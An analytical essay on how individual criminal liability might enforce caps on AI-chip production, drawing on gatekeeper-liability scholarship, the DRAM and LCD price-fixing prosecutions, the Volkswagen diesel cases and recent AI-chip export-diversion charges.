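If a toolmaker's service engineer refused to maintain a fab's machines, the employer would probably send a colleague, and the machines might run for weeks before they needed either of them. The toolmaker has much more power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that fabs use for the most advanced chips, and a fab could not keep them running indefinitely without ASML's parts and expertise. However, a machine's wafer count may not show how many wafers became AI chips and how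 many became phone processors. The toolmaker also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a handful of very large customers. A government that wants the toolmaker to act as a gatekeeper should therefore put the duty on the company and give it access to the declared production figures.

Several gatekeepers do not necessarily provide more protection than one. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) points out that how well each gatekeeper deters fraud can depend on the others, and that splitting up their services leaves gaps. Huang notes that each also has an incentive to save effort and rely on the others. A planner might assume that the packaging firm checks the totals, while the packaging firm assumes that the signatory does. In his later article, Tuch proposes encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to share what they know. For AI chips, this could be as simple as letting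 the memory supplier and the packaging firm compare the quantities each has handled for a customer.

### How much fault to require

A legislature also has to decide what prosecutors must prove about a person's state of mind. Suppose the head of operations tells a planner, in conversation, to start 500 extra AI wafers a month and record them as test wafers. A process engineer wonders why so many test wafers are going through the whole production line, but doesn't ask. The signatory approves the declaration without comparing it with memory purchases. The chief executive knows only that revenue is above forecast.

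| Standard | What prosecutors must prove | Whom it would probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person's purpose was to exceed the cap or hide the excess | Head of operations, if the planner testifies; planner, from the false records |
| Knowledge | The person knew that the chips were undeclared | The same two, without a dispute about their motives |
| Recklessness | The person was aware of a serious risk and ignored it | Also the process engineer, if there is evidence of the suspicion |
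| Negligence | A reasonable person in that post would have noticed | Also the signatory, and possibly the chief executive |
| Position | The person had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation | Head of operations, signatory and chief executive, whatever they knew |

A planner who knowingly falsifies records is an accomplice under the ordinary criminal law of most countries, so prosecutors would not need a special theory of gatekeeper liability. Such a theory makes a difference only for people who did not knowingly help but could have intervened, such as the process engineer and the signatory. The boundary between the two groups is not sharp, because US courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This might cover the engineer who chose not to ask.

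The US responsible corporate officer doctrine is a precedent for liability by position. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Shapira and Eckstein, 2024) traces it to the Supreme Court case *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the Court upheld his conviction without proof that he knew about the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain that had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

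This doctrine would work very well against oral orders, because prosecutors would not have to prove what the head of operations said. But a chief executive would also be guilty under it if the fab manager had hidden the extra output from head office. That may be tolerable if the penalty is small, as it was for Park, who was fined $250 for a misdemeanour. Imposing several years in prison under the same standard would go far beyond these cases, and a country's courts might well resist it.

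A weaker fault standard increases the risk that an unexpectedly good yield becomes a crime. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 AI chips each, and expects 70% of the chips to work. It expects to make 420,000 chips, which is exactly its cap. If 75% work, it will make 450,000 chips from the same number of wafers and exceed the cap by 7%.

The law could punish only concealment by letting the company report the surplus within a fixed period and count it against the following year's cap. But the company could then claim a yield of 70% when the true figure was 75% and sell the other 30,000 chips for about $930 million at the 2025 price. It would have to falsify its test results to do this, and the engineers who work on improving the yield would be among the first to notice. They would be much better gatekeepers against this kind of cheating than against extra wafers.

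Checking too little is different from lying. A Heritage Foundation chapter on securities fraud proposes keeping criminal penalties for the fraud itself and using civil penalties to encourage companies to prevent it, since no company should spend unlimited sums on prevention. On this view, a signatory who lied could go to prison, while a careless signatory, or a company that gave the signatory no time to check, would pay a civil penalty.

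### Costs for honest companies and engineers

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers who cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones raise their prices to cover the risk of liability, which may drive away only the honest clients.

In an invented example, a packaging firm has twenty customers, one of which is cheating. Under strict liability, the firm must pay a $100 million fine if inspectors discover the cheating, however careful the firm was. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $20 million, which the firm passes on as a charge of $1 million per customer. If five honest customers find this too expensive and leave, the charge for the remaining fifteen rises to $1.33 million, which may persuade others to leave. The cheating customer stands to gain $200 million, so it would willingly pay any of these prices.

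Hamdani also sees a benefit in greater liability, which gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and stop misconduct. In the example, a firm that could identify the cheat by asking for a production certificate would have no reason to charge the other nineteen more. Even if it did, honest customers would probably stay, because $1 million is the price of only about 32 AI chips and they have few alternatives. The problem therefore seems manageable for firms in this industry.

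The problem might be worse for individual engineers, who cannot charge each customer for the risk and can take their skills elsewhere. If an engineer faced a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a wrongful two-year sentence, valued as before at $2 million, the expected cost would be $2,000 a year. A small pay rise would cover that but might not reassure everyone. Some might move to companies that make phone processors, or refuse lawful orders whenever the paperwork looked odd.

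Some evidence suggests that firms show this kind of caution. Alzola cites a member of the US audit regulator's board, who said in 2005 that some small public companies were finding it harder to hire a large accounting firm. Huang describes banks that withdrew from Caribbean countries to avoid liability for money laundering, which cut off lawful customers too. Cunningham writes that auditors have long resisted any duty to look for fraud, because they could then be held liable for failing to find it. These examples are only weak evidence that engineers would leave, because a bank can drop a customer much more easily than an engineer can change careers.

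The best reply to this objection is to give engineers a clear and easy way to avoid liability. If refusing to work on a batch that had no authorisation number were always a complete defence, and the employer could not lawfully punish the refusal, an engineer would have little to fear from ordinary work. A duty to "take reasonable care" that the company stayed within its cap would not give engineers that certainty.

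### Whether juniors would take the blame

In the example of the oral order, the written evidence points to the planner, who entered the false records, while the head of operations left none. A prosecutor who wanted a quick conviction would start with the planner and might stop there. This worry is realistic, since a US court sent a Volkswagen engineer to prison over the company's diesel-emissions fraud before any of its board members had stood trial.

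Senior managers can also protect themselves by hiring outside experts. Shapira and Eckstein argue that executives use shareholders' money to buy "plausible deniability" from law firms and consultants who design and check compliance programmes. These advisers are rarely sued when a programme fails, because plaintiffs must show that the adviser acted in bad faith. That usually requires internal documents, which are held by executives who don't want them used in court. A chipmaker could pay a consultant to approve its system for counting chips, and its signatory could then claim to have relied on an expert. Shapira and Eckstein would give companies credit for using outside advisers only if the advisers faced a meaningful threat of liability or, at a minimum, had to disclose their work.

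A legislature could shift legal risk from planners towards executives by requiring a named executive to approve in writing every increase in AI wafer starts. An oral order would then be invalid, and a planner could refuse it by asking for the written approval. Prosecutors could also offer the planner immunity in exchange for evidence against the head of operations, but this would help only if they could bring the head of operations to trial and the court believed the planner.

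Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would help junior employees earlier. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, and those who did so in good faith would receive immunity. A process engineer would not have to investigate the company or stop the production line, which few engineers could do.

The difficulty is how far the immunity should extend. Narrow immunity might leave people worse off for reporting, because the report proves they had noticed warning signs. Broad immunity gives them less reason to keep checking after they report. Tuch supports the proposal despite this problem. The problem seems less serious for a process engineer than for the investment banks he has in mind, because the engineer has no general duty to check the company's figures. A signatory does have that duty, and with broad immunity could report a vague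 suspicion every year and then approve whatever number the head of operations supplied.

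## The memory-chip and display price-fixing prosecutions

US courts have already sent chip executives to prison for fixing prices. The first group worked for makers of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory in computers and servers. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix) and Micron all took part in the DRAM cartel, and the high-bandwidth memory they supply for AI chips is a kind of DRAM. A second case, over liquid crystal display (LCD) panels, led to longer prison sentences for executives from Taiwan.

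### How the DRAM cartel came to light

Between April 1999 and June 2002, sales managers at the memory makers agreed in meetings and phone calls on the prices they would charge a handful of large computer makers, including Dell, Compaq, IBM and Apple. They then exchanged sales figures to check that everyone was keeping to the agreement. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Executives Indicted* (2006), prosecutors also alleged that some of them rigged an online auction held by Compaq in November 2001, either by bidding high or by not bidding. The department's *Samsung Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) mentions an auction a week later at Sun Microsystems, another computer maker.

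AnandTech's *DRAM Price Fixing* traces the investigation to 2002, when American computer makers complained to the Justice Department after memory prices had stayed high through an economic slowdown that should have lowered them. In June of that year, a federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that can demand evidence and approve criminal charges, ordered Micron to hand over documents about its contacts with competitors.

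Micron received leniency for its complete cooperation, so it was not prosecuted and paid no criminal fine (Mark, 2005, *Price-Fixing Costs Samsung $300M*). The order of events suggests that its confession strengthened an investigation that had already begun, although Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026) credits the company with blowing the whistle. Computer makers had complained, and one of Micron's managers hid his notes in response to the grand jury's demand. Hitachi, which had helped to found the Japanese memory maker Elpida, also promised to cooperate. The Department of Justice (2006) set out the terms of Hitachi's non-prosecution agreement in January 2006, the month Elpida agreed to plead guilty.

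Four companies pleaded guilty. Samsung was fined $300 million, Hynix $185 million, the German manufacturer Infineon $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Fines on individuals brought the total to more than $730 million, then the second-largest in any US criminal antitrust investigation. That was less than a tenth of the $7.7 billion in US DRAM sales in 2004 alone. Werden and his co-authors estimated that a cartel's fines should be about twice the annual sales it affected. The comparison is rough, because this cartel fixed prices only for certain customers and its members also had to settle private lawsuits. One settlement cost them $345 million in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

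### Who went to prison

Prosecutors charged 18 people, according to the Department of Justice (2007). The table combines its list of those charged with details from the department's *Four Infineon Technologies Executives Agree to Plead Guilty* (2004), *Four Korean Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) and *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006).

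| Company | Person | Post during the cartel | Guilty plea | Sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Alfred Censullo | Regional sales manager | January 2004 (obstruction of justice) | 6 months' home detention | None listed |
| Infineon | Heinrich Florian | Vice-president, sales, marketing and logistics | December 2004 | 6 months in prison | $250,000 |
| Infineon | Günter Hefner | Vice-president, sales | December 2004 | 5 months | $250,000 |
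| Infineon | Peter Schaefer | Vice-president, marketing, sales and logistics, US subsidiary | December 2004 | 4 months | $250,000 |
| Infineon | T. Rudd Corwin | Vice-president, customer marketing and sales, US subsidiary | December 2004 | 4 months | $250,000 |
| Hynix | Dae Soo Kim | General manager, worldwide sales and marketing | March 2006 | 8 months | $250,000 |
| Hynix | Chae Kyun Chung | Director, global strategic account sales | March 2006 | 7 months | $250,000 |
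| Hynix | Kun Chul Suh | Senior manager, memory product marketing | March 2006 | 6 months | $250,000 |
| Hynix | Choon Yub Choi | General manager, marketing and sales support, German subsidiary | March 2006 | 5 months | $250,000 |
| Samsung | Sun Woo Lee | Senior manager, DRAM sales | April 2006 | 8 months | $250,000 |
| Samsung | Yeongho Kang | Associate director, DRAM marketing, US subsidiary | April 2006 | 7 months | $250,000 |
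| Samsung | Young Woo Lee | Sales director, German subsidiary | August 2006 | 7 months | $250,000 |
| Samsung | Thomas Quinn | Vice-president, memory marketing, US subsidiary | November 2006 | 8 months | $250,000 |
| Samsung | Young Hwan Park | Vice-president, sales | December 2006 | 10 months | $250,000 |
| Samsung | Il Ung Kim | Vice-president, marketing, memory division | April 2007 (scheduled) | 14 months | $250,000 |
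| Elpida | D. James Sogas | Executive | December 2006 | 7 months | $250,000 |
| Hynix | Gary Swanson | Senior vice-president, memory sales and marketing, US subsidiary | None; mistrial in March 2008 | None | None |
| Samsung | Young Bae Rha | Vice-president, sales and marketing, memory division | None; charges pending in March 2008 | None | None |

Whenever the Justice Department stated a person's job, it was in sales or marketing. Prosecutors charged no process engineers, fab managers or chief executives of parent companies. This probably reflects the nature of the offence more than any policy of sparing engineers, since the people who fix prices are those who quote them to customers.

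Twelve of the 15 people who admitted price-fixing were German or Korean. They agreed to US prison terms without being extradited, partly, it seems, because an open US charge would have made foreign travel risky. In 2005 the Department of Justice said that all four Infineon executives, three of them German citizens, were serving their terms.

The median sentence was seven months, about a fifth of the three-year maximum that applied at the time and much less than the two years in the invented chipmaker example. If the engineer in that example would give up $1 million to avoid a year in prison, seven months and a $250,000 fine would be equivalent to losing about $830,000. With an overall 0.08 risk of being punished, the engineer's expected cost would be about $67,000, less than half of what the engineer would lose by refusing to help.

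Punishment also came late. The first guilty pleas to price-fixing came two and a half years after the cartel ended, and Il Ung Kim's came almost five years after it ended.

Prosecutors won 16 convictions from 18 charges, but that rate leaves out participants who were never charged. The companies' plea agreements largely determined who escaped charges. Infineon's agreement protected some high-level employees but not others, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Infineon agrees $160mn price-fixing penalty*. Samsung's excluded seven officials from protection, as Mark reported, and prosecutors later charged seven Samsung employees, presumably the same ones. Nobody has published the number of employees who knew about the cartel, so the chance that a typical participant would go to prison is unknown.

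No one at Micron faced a price-fixing charge. Censullo's offence was tampering with evidence. After he learned of the grand jury's demand, he altered his handwritten notes of telephone conferences in which Micron's sales managers had discussed competitors' prices. He also removed 14 notebook pages on which the alterations were visible to the naked eye, according to the Department of Justice's *Micron Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing a Price-Fixing Investigation* (2003). The Justice Department's announcements contradict both the conspiracy plea and the prison term that InternetNews' *More Indictments in DRAM Price-Fixing Probe* attributes to a Micron executive.

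Gary Swanson of Hynix was the only defendant to be tried by a jury. Four of his Hynix colleagues had already pleaded guilty and promised to help prosecutors. The jurors nevertheless told the court twice that they could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial on 6 March 2008, according to May (2008) in *Mistrial Declared in DRAM Price Fixing Suit Against Executive*. Ernst (2008) reported in *No 2nd Trial For Exec In DRAM Price-Fixing Suit* that prosecutors dropped the charges later that month. Young Bae Rha, a Korean citizen living in Korea, had not come to the United States to answer his charge.

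### What happened to their careers

Young Hwan Park was Samsung's vice-president of sales when he helped fix prices. By December 2006, when he agreed to plead guilty, he was president of Samsung's US memory subsidiary, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). Samsung had pleaded guilty more than a year earlier. An Infineon spokesman said that two of the company's four convicted executives had left and that it had moved the other two to new divisions, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Infineon executives guilty of price fixing*.

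These are only a few careers from one industry. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), a group that campaigns for stricter competition enforcement, tried to trace all 103 managers known to have received prison sentences in US cartel cases between 1995 and 2010. It found 35. Nine were working again for the company that had employed them during the cartel, and nine more appeared to be at a different company in the same industry. The other 17 were in prison, out of work, in another industry or dead.

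The Institute thinks this share, about half, is probably too low, because some people may have returned to their old industry without leaving a trace online. It could also be too high, since a manager who goes back to a prominent job is easier to find than one who opens a shop. The true share was between 17%, if none of the 68 untraced managers returned, and 83%, if all of them did.

Even the middle of that range would weaken deterrence. For the executive in the invented example, most of the threat came from losing a $3 million salary for eight years. If that executive has an even chance of getting an equivalent job straight after prison, the expected loss of salary falls from $24 million to $12 million. Adding the prison term, valued at $10 million, brings the total penalty to $22 million. At a risk of 0.08, the expected penalty is about $1.8 million, which is less than the $2 million bonus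 for making the extra chips, so the executive would now go ahead.

It is harder to establish whether the memory companies paid their employees' fines, because the Justice Department's announcements show who owed each $250,000 but not who eventually paid it. The American Antitrust Institute believed that reimbursement might already be illegal but found the law unclear. It asked the Department to make every company that pleaded guilty promise not to pay its employees' fines or reward them for going to prison. Each company would also promise not to hire convicted members of the same cartel for five years after their sentences. This hiring rule would work much like a personal ban, but it would bind the company instead of the individual.

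*Does Price Fixing Benefit Corporate Managers?* examines top managers at cartel firms in general and finds that they have greater job security and larger cash bonuses. Their employers rarely hold them to account, and they seem to hide the cartel from their boards and auditors. Because authorities seldom punish individuals, the finding is weak evidence of how companies treat the few who go to prison. But it suggests that a manager deciding whether to break the law sees colleagues who did so and prospered.

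### The LCD case

From September 2001 to December 2006, makers of LCD panels met monthly in hotel rooms, karaoke bars and tea rooms around Taiwan to fix prices. Most of the companies that prosecutors charged pleaded guilty. AU Optronics, a Taiwanese manufacturer, refused and went to trial with five of its executives.

In March 2012, after an eight-week trial, the jury convicted AU Optronics, its former president Hsuan Bin Chen and its former executive vice-president Hui Hsiung. Each man received three years in prison and a $200,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine* (2012). The jury acquitted two other executives and could not agree on the fifth, Shiu Lung Leung, a senior manager in the desktop display business. A second jury convicted Leung, and he received two years in prison and a $50,000 fine,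 according to the department's *AU Optronics Corporation Executive Sentenced for Role in LCD Price-Fixing Conspiracy*.

Chen and Hsiung received far longer terms than the executives who had pleaded guilty. Their sentences brought the total for the 12 executives convicted by then to 4,871 days, and the other ten averaged about nine months each. Chen and Hsiung held higher posts than most of those who pleaded guilty, so their refusal to cooperate may explain only part of the difference.

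The sentences were also much lighter than the ten years prosecutors had requested. Congress had made ten years the new maximum for price-fixing in June 2004, while the LCD cartel was still running. According to Elias (2012), in *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing*, Judge Susan Illston called the evidence of guilt overwhelming and said the men had known they were breaking the law. But she refused to impose ten years because she thought they had acted from a sincere belief that they were helping an industry in trouble from overproduction and falling prices, with "relatively little personal motivation".

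An executive who exceeded a production cap could try the same defence by arguing that the company needed the revenue to survive or that customers were desperate for chips. The defence would be weaker if the executive had earned a bonus for the extra output. A judge might also think undeclared AI chips endanger the public, and would then give little weight to the executive's loyalty to the company.

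Prosecutors also sought a $1 billion fine against the company, and the court imposed $500 million. The prosecutors considered that amount a "cost-of-doing-business fine" for such a successful cartel, according to CorpWatch's *Taiwanese Display Manufacturer Fined $500 Million for Price-Fixing*. AU Optronics's lawyer told the court that the company had only $80 million in cash and that immediate payment would lead its lenders to demand repayment of $6.5 billion in loans. The judge let the company pay in instalments. Coffee's deterrence trap was thus a practical problem for a large electronics manufacturer, even at half the fine prosecutors wanted.

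Chen was still vice-chairman of the company's board on the day of his sentencing, six months after the jury convicted him.

Six executives stood trial in the DRAM and LCD cases. Juries convicted three, one of them at a retrial, and acquitted two, while Swanson's jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors won most of their convictions through guilty pleas. A defendant is more likely to plead guilty if colleagues and competitors are already giving evidence, and prosecutors might find fewer such witnesses when a single company has made undeclared chips. By 2013, prosecutors had charged 22 LCD executives. Thirteen had pleaded guilty or been found guilty, two had been acquitted, and some of the other seven had probably stayed outside the United States.

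### Later allegations against the memory makers

Buyers, state governments and a competitor continued to sue memory makers long after the DRAM executives had left prison. In 2012 Elpida, Hynix, Infineon and Micron each paid $43,750 to settle with Connecticut without admitting liability, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Reaches $175,000 Settlement With Four Manufacturers of Computer Memory Product* (2012). In a separate suit, the chip designer Rambus claimed more than $12 billion from Micron and Hynix for an alleged conspiracy against its technology. A jury found for the manufacturers, according to HotHardware's *Rambus Shares Plummet After Losing Price-Fixing Case Against Micron, Hynix*.

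Buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in 2018, alleging that they had agreed to restrict supply between 2016 and 2018. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2020, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2022. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of the ruling, simultaneous output cuts by three competitors looked like ordinary behaviour in a market with few sellers. O'Melveny's *Making History*, an account by Samsung's own lawyers, adds that a second group of buyers then dropped its appeal. The law firm Glancy Prongay & Murray, which was recruiting shareholders to sue Micron, said that Chinese investigators were reported in November 2018 to have found "massive evidence" against Micron and two other companies. No penalty appears to have followed.

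A new suit has got further. In June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring since October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, partly by moving production to high-bandwidth memory. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, as The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reported. She wrote that the complaint described competitors acting together, not just watching one another. The companies must answer by 7 December. She has not found that they broke the law, and the suit is civil, so it cannot send anyone to prison.

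Vickers (2026) reports in *US consumers allege Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron revived DRAM cartel* that the plaintiffs also allege the companies rehired and rewarded executives who had gone to prison for the earlier cartel. If the case reaches trial, the companies' personnel records could show much more about those executives' careers than outsiders have been able to find.

### Did the sentences deter anyone?

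The memory-chip and display prosecutions don't show whether the threat of prison deters price-fixing. They punished cartels that had already operated, and they provide no comparison with an industry where only companies were fined. Justice Department officials were nonetheless confident that it does. When the Hynix executives agreed to plead guilty in 2006, the head of the Antitrust Division called prison "the most potent deterrent to illegal cartel activity".

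The LCD cartel gives some reason to doubt that the threat of prison deters price-fixing. Its members kept meeting for two years after the Infineon executives pleaded guilty to fixing memory-chip prices. By March 2006, Korean executives at Hynix and Samsung had also agreed to go to prison, yet the LCD meetings continued until December. The threat of prison, including the new ten-year maximum, did not make these companies stop promptly. It may have discouraged other cartels from forming, but court records would not show this.

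The 2026 lawsuit does not settle whether prison sentences deter price-fixing. If its allegations are true, two companies whose managers had gone to prison, and a third that had confessed, colluded again about twenty years later. But most of the people in charge had probably changed by then, and their own expectations of punishment would matter more than their predecessors' sentences. If the allegations are false, many things besides fear of prison could still explain the absence of a new cartel, such as larger fines or better legal training.

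### How undeclared production differs from a cartel

A production cap would resemble a cartel, because it would hold output below what customers wanted to buy. The closest counterpart to an undeclared producer is a cartel member that cheats by selling more than its agreed share. Competition authorities have no reason to prosecute that company for its extra output, because the extra output lowers prices. The DRAM and LCD defendants broke the law by agreeing with competitors to keep prices up.

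Dell and the other computer makers paid too much for memory and had the staff to notice it. A customer who buys undeclared AI chips has little reason to complain, because it gets something it could not obtain lawfully and would also be in trouble if inspectors found out. Competitors are the most likely to complain. A chipmaker that kept to its quota would lose sales to one that cheated, and an AI company might wonder how a competitor had obtained so many chips. Neither would have evidence as clear as an inflated invoice to show the authorities.

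A price-fixer must also trust people at other companies, any of whom may confess first. Micron could give evidence against four competitors because its managers had dealt with theirs. A chipmaker can exceed its quota without any agreement with competitors. A memory supplier that did not know about the excess would have no offence to confess, but it could hand over its sales records.

Undeclared production would be easier to prove than price-fixing in one respect. Prosecutors and plaintiffs in cartel cases must show that competitors made an agreement, and the suit over the 2016–2018 supply cuts failed because parallel cuts were not enough to show one. The law could make the false declaration an offence, and a count of the chips would then prove most of it. Linking the count to individuals would be difficult. A process engineer who runs another batch of wafers can claim to be doing routine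 work, whereas a sales manager who meets a competitor in a karaoke bar to discuss prices hardly can.

A cap could also make it easier for chipmakers to fix prices. The DRAM makers exchanged sales figures to police their agreement, and inspectors would need similar figures to enforce a cap. If competing chipmakers shared those figures directly, they might use them to collude. Legislators could reduce this risk by having each company send its figures only to the monitoring body.

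Among the defendants' conduct, Censullo's most resembles hiding undeclared chip output. Prosecutors had to prove that he had altered and concealed evidence, but not that he had fixed a price. A planner who relabelled undeclared wafers as test wafers after inspectors had asked for the production records could face a similar charge. Censullo's offence carried a maximum sentence of ten years, more than three times the maximum for price-fixing at the time, but he served six months of home detention.

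## Prosecutions of engineers and managers who hid violations from regulators

Censullo altered his notes after an investigation had begun. At Volkswagen, engineers built the concealment into the cars, and their colleagues then certified those cars to regulators year after year. A chipmaker with undeclared output would similarly have to keep reporting that it obeyed a limit it was breaking.

### What Volkswagen's software hid

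In about 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and found that they could not make it meet the stricter US emissions standards. Instead, they wrote software to cheat the tests. It detected whether a car was on the road or being officially tested on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. On the road, the software cut back many of the emissions controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 30 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standards allowed.

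James Liang, who joined Volkswagen in 1983, calibrated the software to recognise the driving patterns of the US tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. Volkswagen needed a new certificate for each model year, and for more than eight years its employees told federal and Californian regulators in meetings that the cars complied. Liang attended some of these meetings. He kept helping his colleagues lie after an outside study had measured far higher emissions on the road than on the dynamometer.

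Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in Michigan, first learned of the software in the summer of 2015, when regulators were already asking questions. He discussed with colleagues how to answer without admitting that the software existed. In August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars and concealed the real reason for the high emissions, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. The fraud became public a month later.

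### The American sentences

Fortune (2016) reported that Liang was the first person US authorities charged. He pleaded guilty in September 2016 and agreed to cooperate. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, although prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and $20,000, according to DW.

Police arrested Schmidt, a German citizen, while he was on holiday in Miami. He faced 11 felony counts, but prosecutors dropped most of them when he pleaded guilty (Fortune, 2017). In December 2017 the same judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him $400,000.

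Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as that of Liang, who had made the software work, although Schmidt's conduct lasted only a few months. The judge took Liang's cooperation into account, which explains part of the difference. Schmidt also admitted obstructing justice. The prosecutor told the court that Schmidt had repeated opportunities to tell regulators the truth and that "every time he chose to lie," Fortune reported.

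Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies. One was obstruction of justice, according to WGBH (2017). The company paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States.

By December 2017, US prosecutors had charged eight current and former Volkswagen executives, but five were still at large in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. The five included people who had led engine development, according to IndustryWeek, so the American courts did not reach some of the managers closest to the original decision.

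### The German trials

The German cases involved more senior people at the company than the American ones but took much longer. The table lists the sentences from both countries. The German ones come mainly from the news agency dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025).

| Person | Post | Country | Sentence | Position in November 2026 |
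|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Diesel engineer | US | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine | Sentenced August 2017 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Manager, US environment and engineering office | US | 7 years in prison, $400,000 fine | Sentenced December 2017 |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | Germany | 4 years 6 months in prison | Appeal pending |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | Germany | 2 years 7 months in prison | Appeal pending |
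| Former head of department | Below board level | Germany | 1 year 10 months, suspended | Appeal pending |
| Former head of development | Management board of the Volkswagen brand | Germany | 1 year 3 months, suspended | Appeal pending |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary | Germany | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment | Final |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of the Volkswagen group | Germany | None | Proceedings provisionally halted |

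The regional court in Braunschweig convicted Hadler, Jelden and the two unnamed men of fraud on 26 May 2025, nearly ten years after the scandal broke. Prosecutors had brought the charges in April 2019. The trial opened in September 2021 and took 175 hearing days. The cases against Liang and Schmidt ended sooner, largely because they pleaded guilty and had no trial.

The most senior defendants received the lightest punishments. The Braunschweig court sent two former heads of technical departments to prison and gave the board member the shortest sentence of the four defendants. The judges put the damage at about €2.1 billion but did not hold all four equally responsible for it. Stadler's suspended sentence followed a negotiated agreement, according to DWN's *Urteile im VW-Skandal*.

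Winterkorn resigned within days of the scandal and denies responsibility. The court separated his case from the others in 2021 because of his health and later halted it because he is unfit to stand trial, cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reported. His case was still on hold on 24 November 2026, when the last of the large Braunschweig trials opened. Prosecutors had charged its six defendants in 2021, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

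For the engineer at the hypothetical chipmaker, Liang's punishment would be equivalent to losing about $3.5 million under the earlier assumptions. A conviction probability of about 0.21 would then be enough to deter that engineer if the detection probability were 0.2.

Volkswagen's record so far falls short even of that. Braunschweig prosecutors had charged 36 people, including Winterkorn, by May 2025. Only four people in the table received unsuspended prison terms, about one for every nine people charged in Braunschweig alone, and two of those terms are under appeal. The trials still running could raise the proportion, but counting people who were never charged would lower it. The presiding judge said that they included some of those with key roles.

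### People accused of diverting AI chips

The United States has also begun to prosecute individuals for concealing where AI chips go. Its export controls require a licence to send advanced chips to China, and people who evade this requirement usually name a false buyer in a country where chips can be sent without a licence.

Three convictions are known. Alan Hao Hsu and his small Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. He and others had used falsified shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets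 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026).

The third person, Ting-Wei Sun, was a broker in the largest case, which concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027.

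According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Sun and two Super Micro managers arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, and later used some to try to deceive a government inspector. Both managers are in the table below, which lists only people with no reported conviction. The table's other details come from the department's account of the Texas case, its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* and *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, and several news reports, including the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent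 $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

| Accused | Post | Charge | Alleged concealment | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Co-founder, director and senior vice-president, Super Micro | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the US | False buyer records, replica servers | Pleaded not guilty; trial due on 2 November 2026 |
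| Ruei-Tsang Chang | General manager, Super Micro's Taiwan office | Same as Liaw | Same as Liaw | Fugitive |
| Benlin Yuan | Chief executive, US subsidiary of a Chinese IT company | Conspiracy to violate export controls | Agreed to tell inspectors not to mention China | Pleaded not guilty |
| Fanyue Gong | Owner of a New York technology company | Conspiracy to smuggle | New labels with a fake company's name | Pleaded not guilty |
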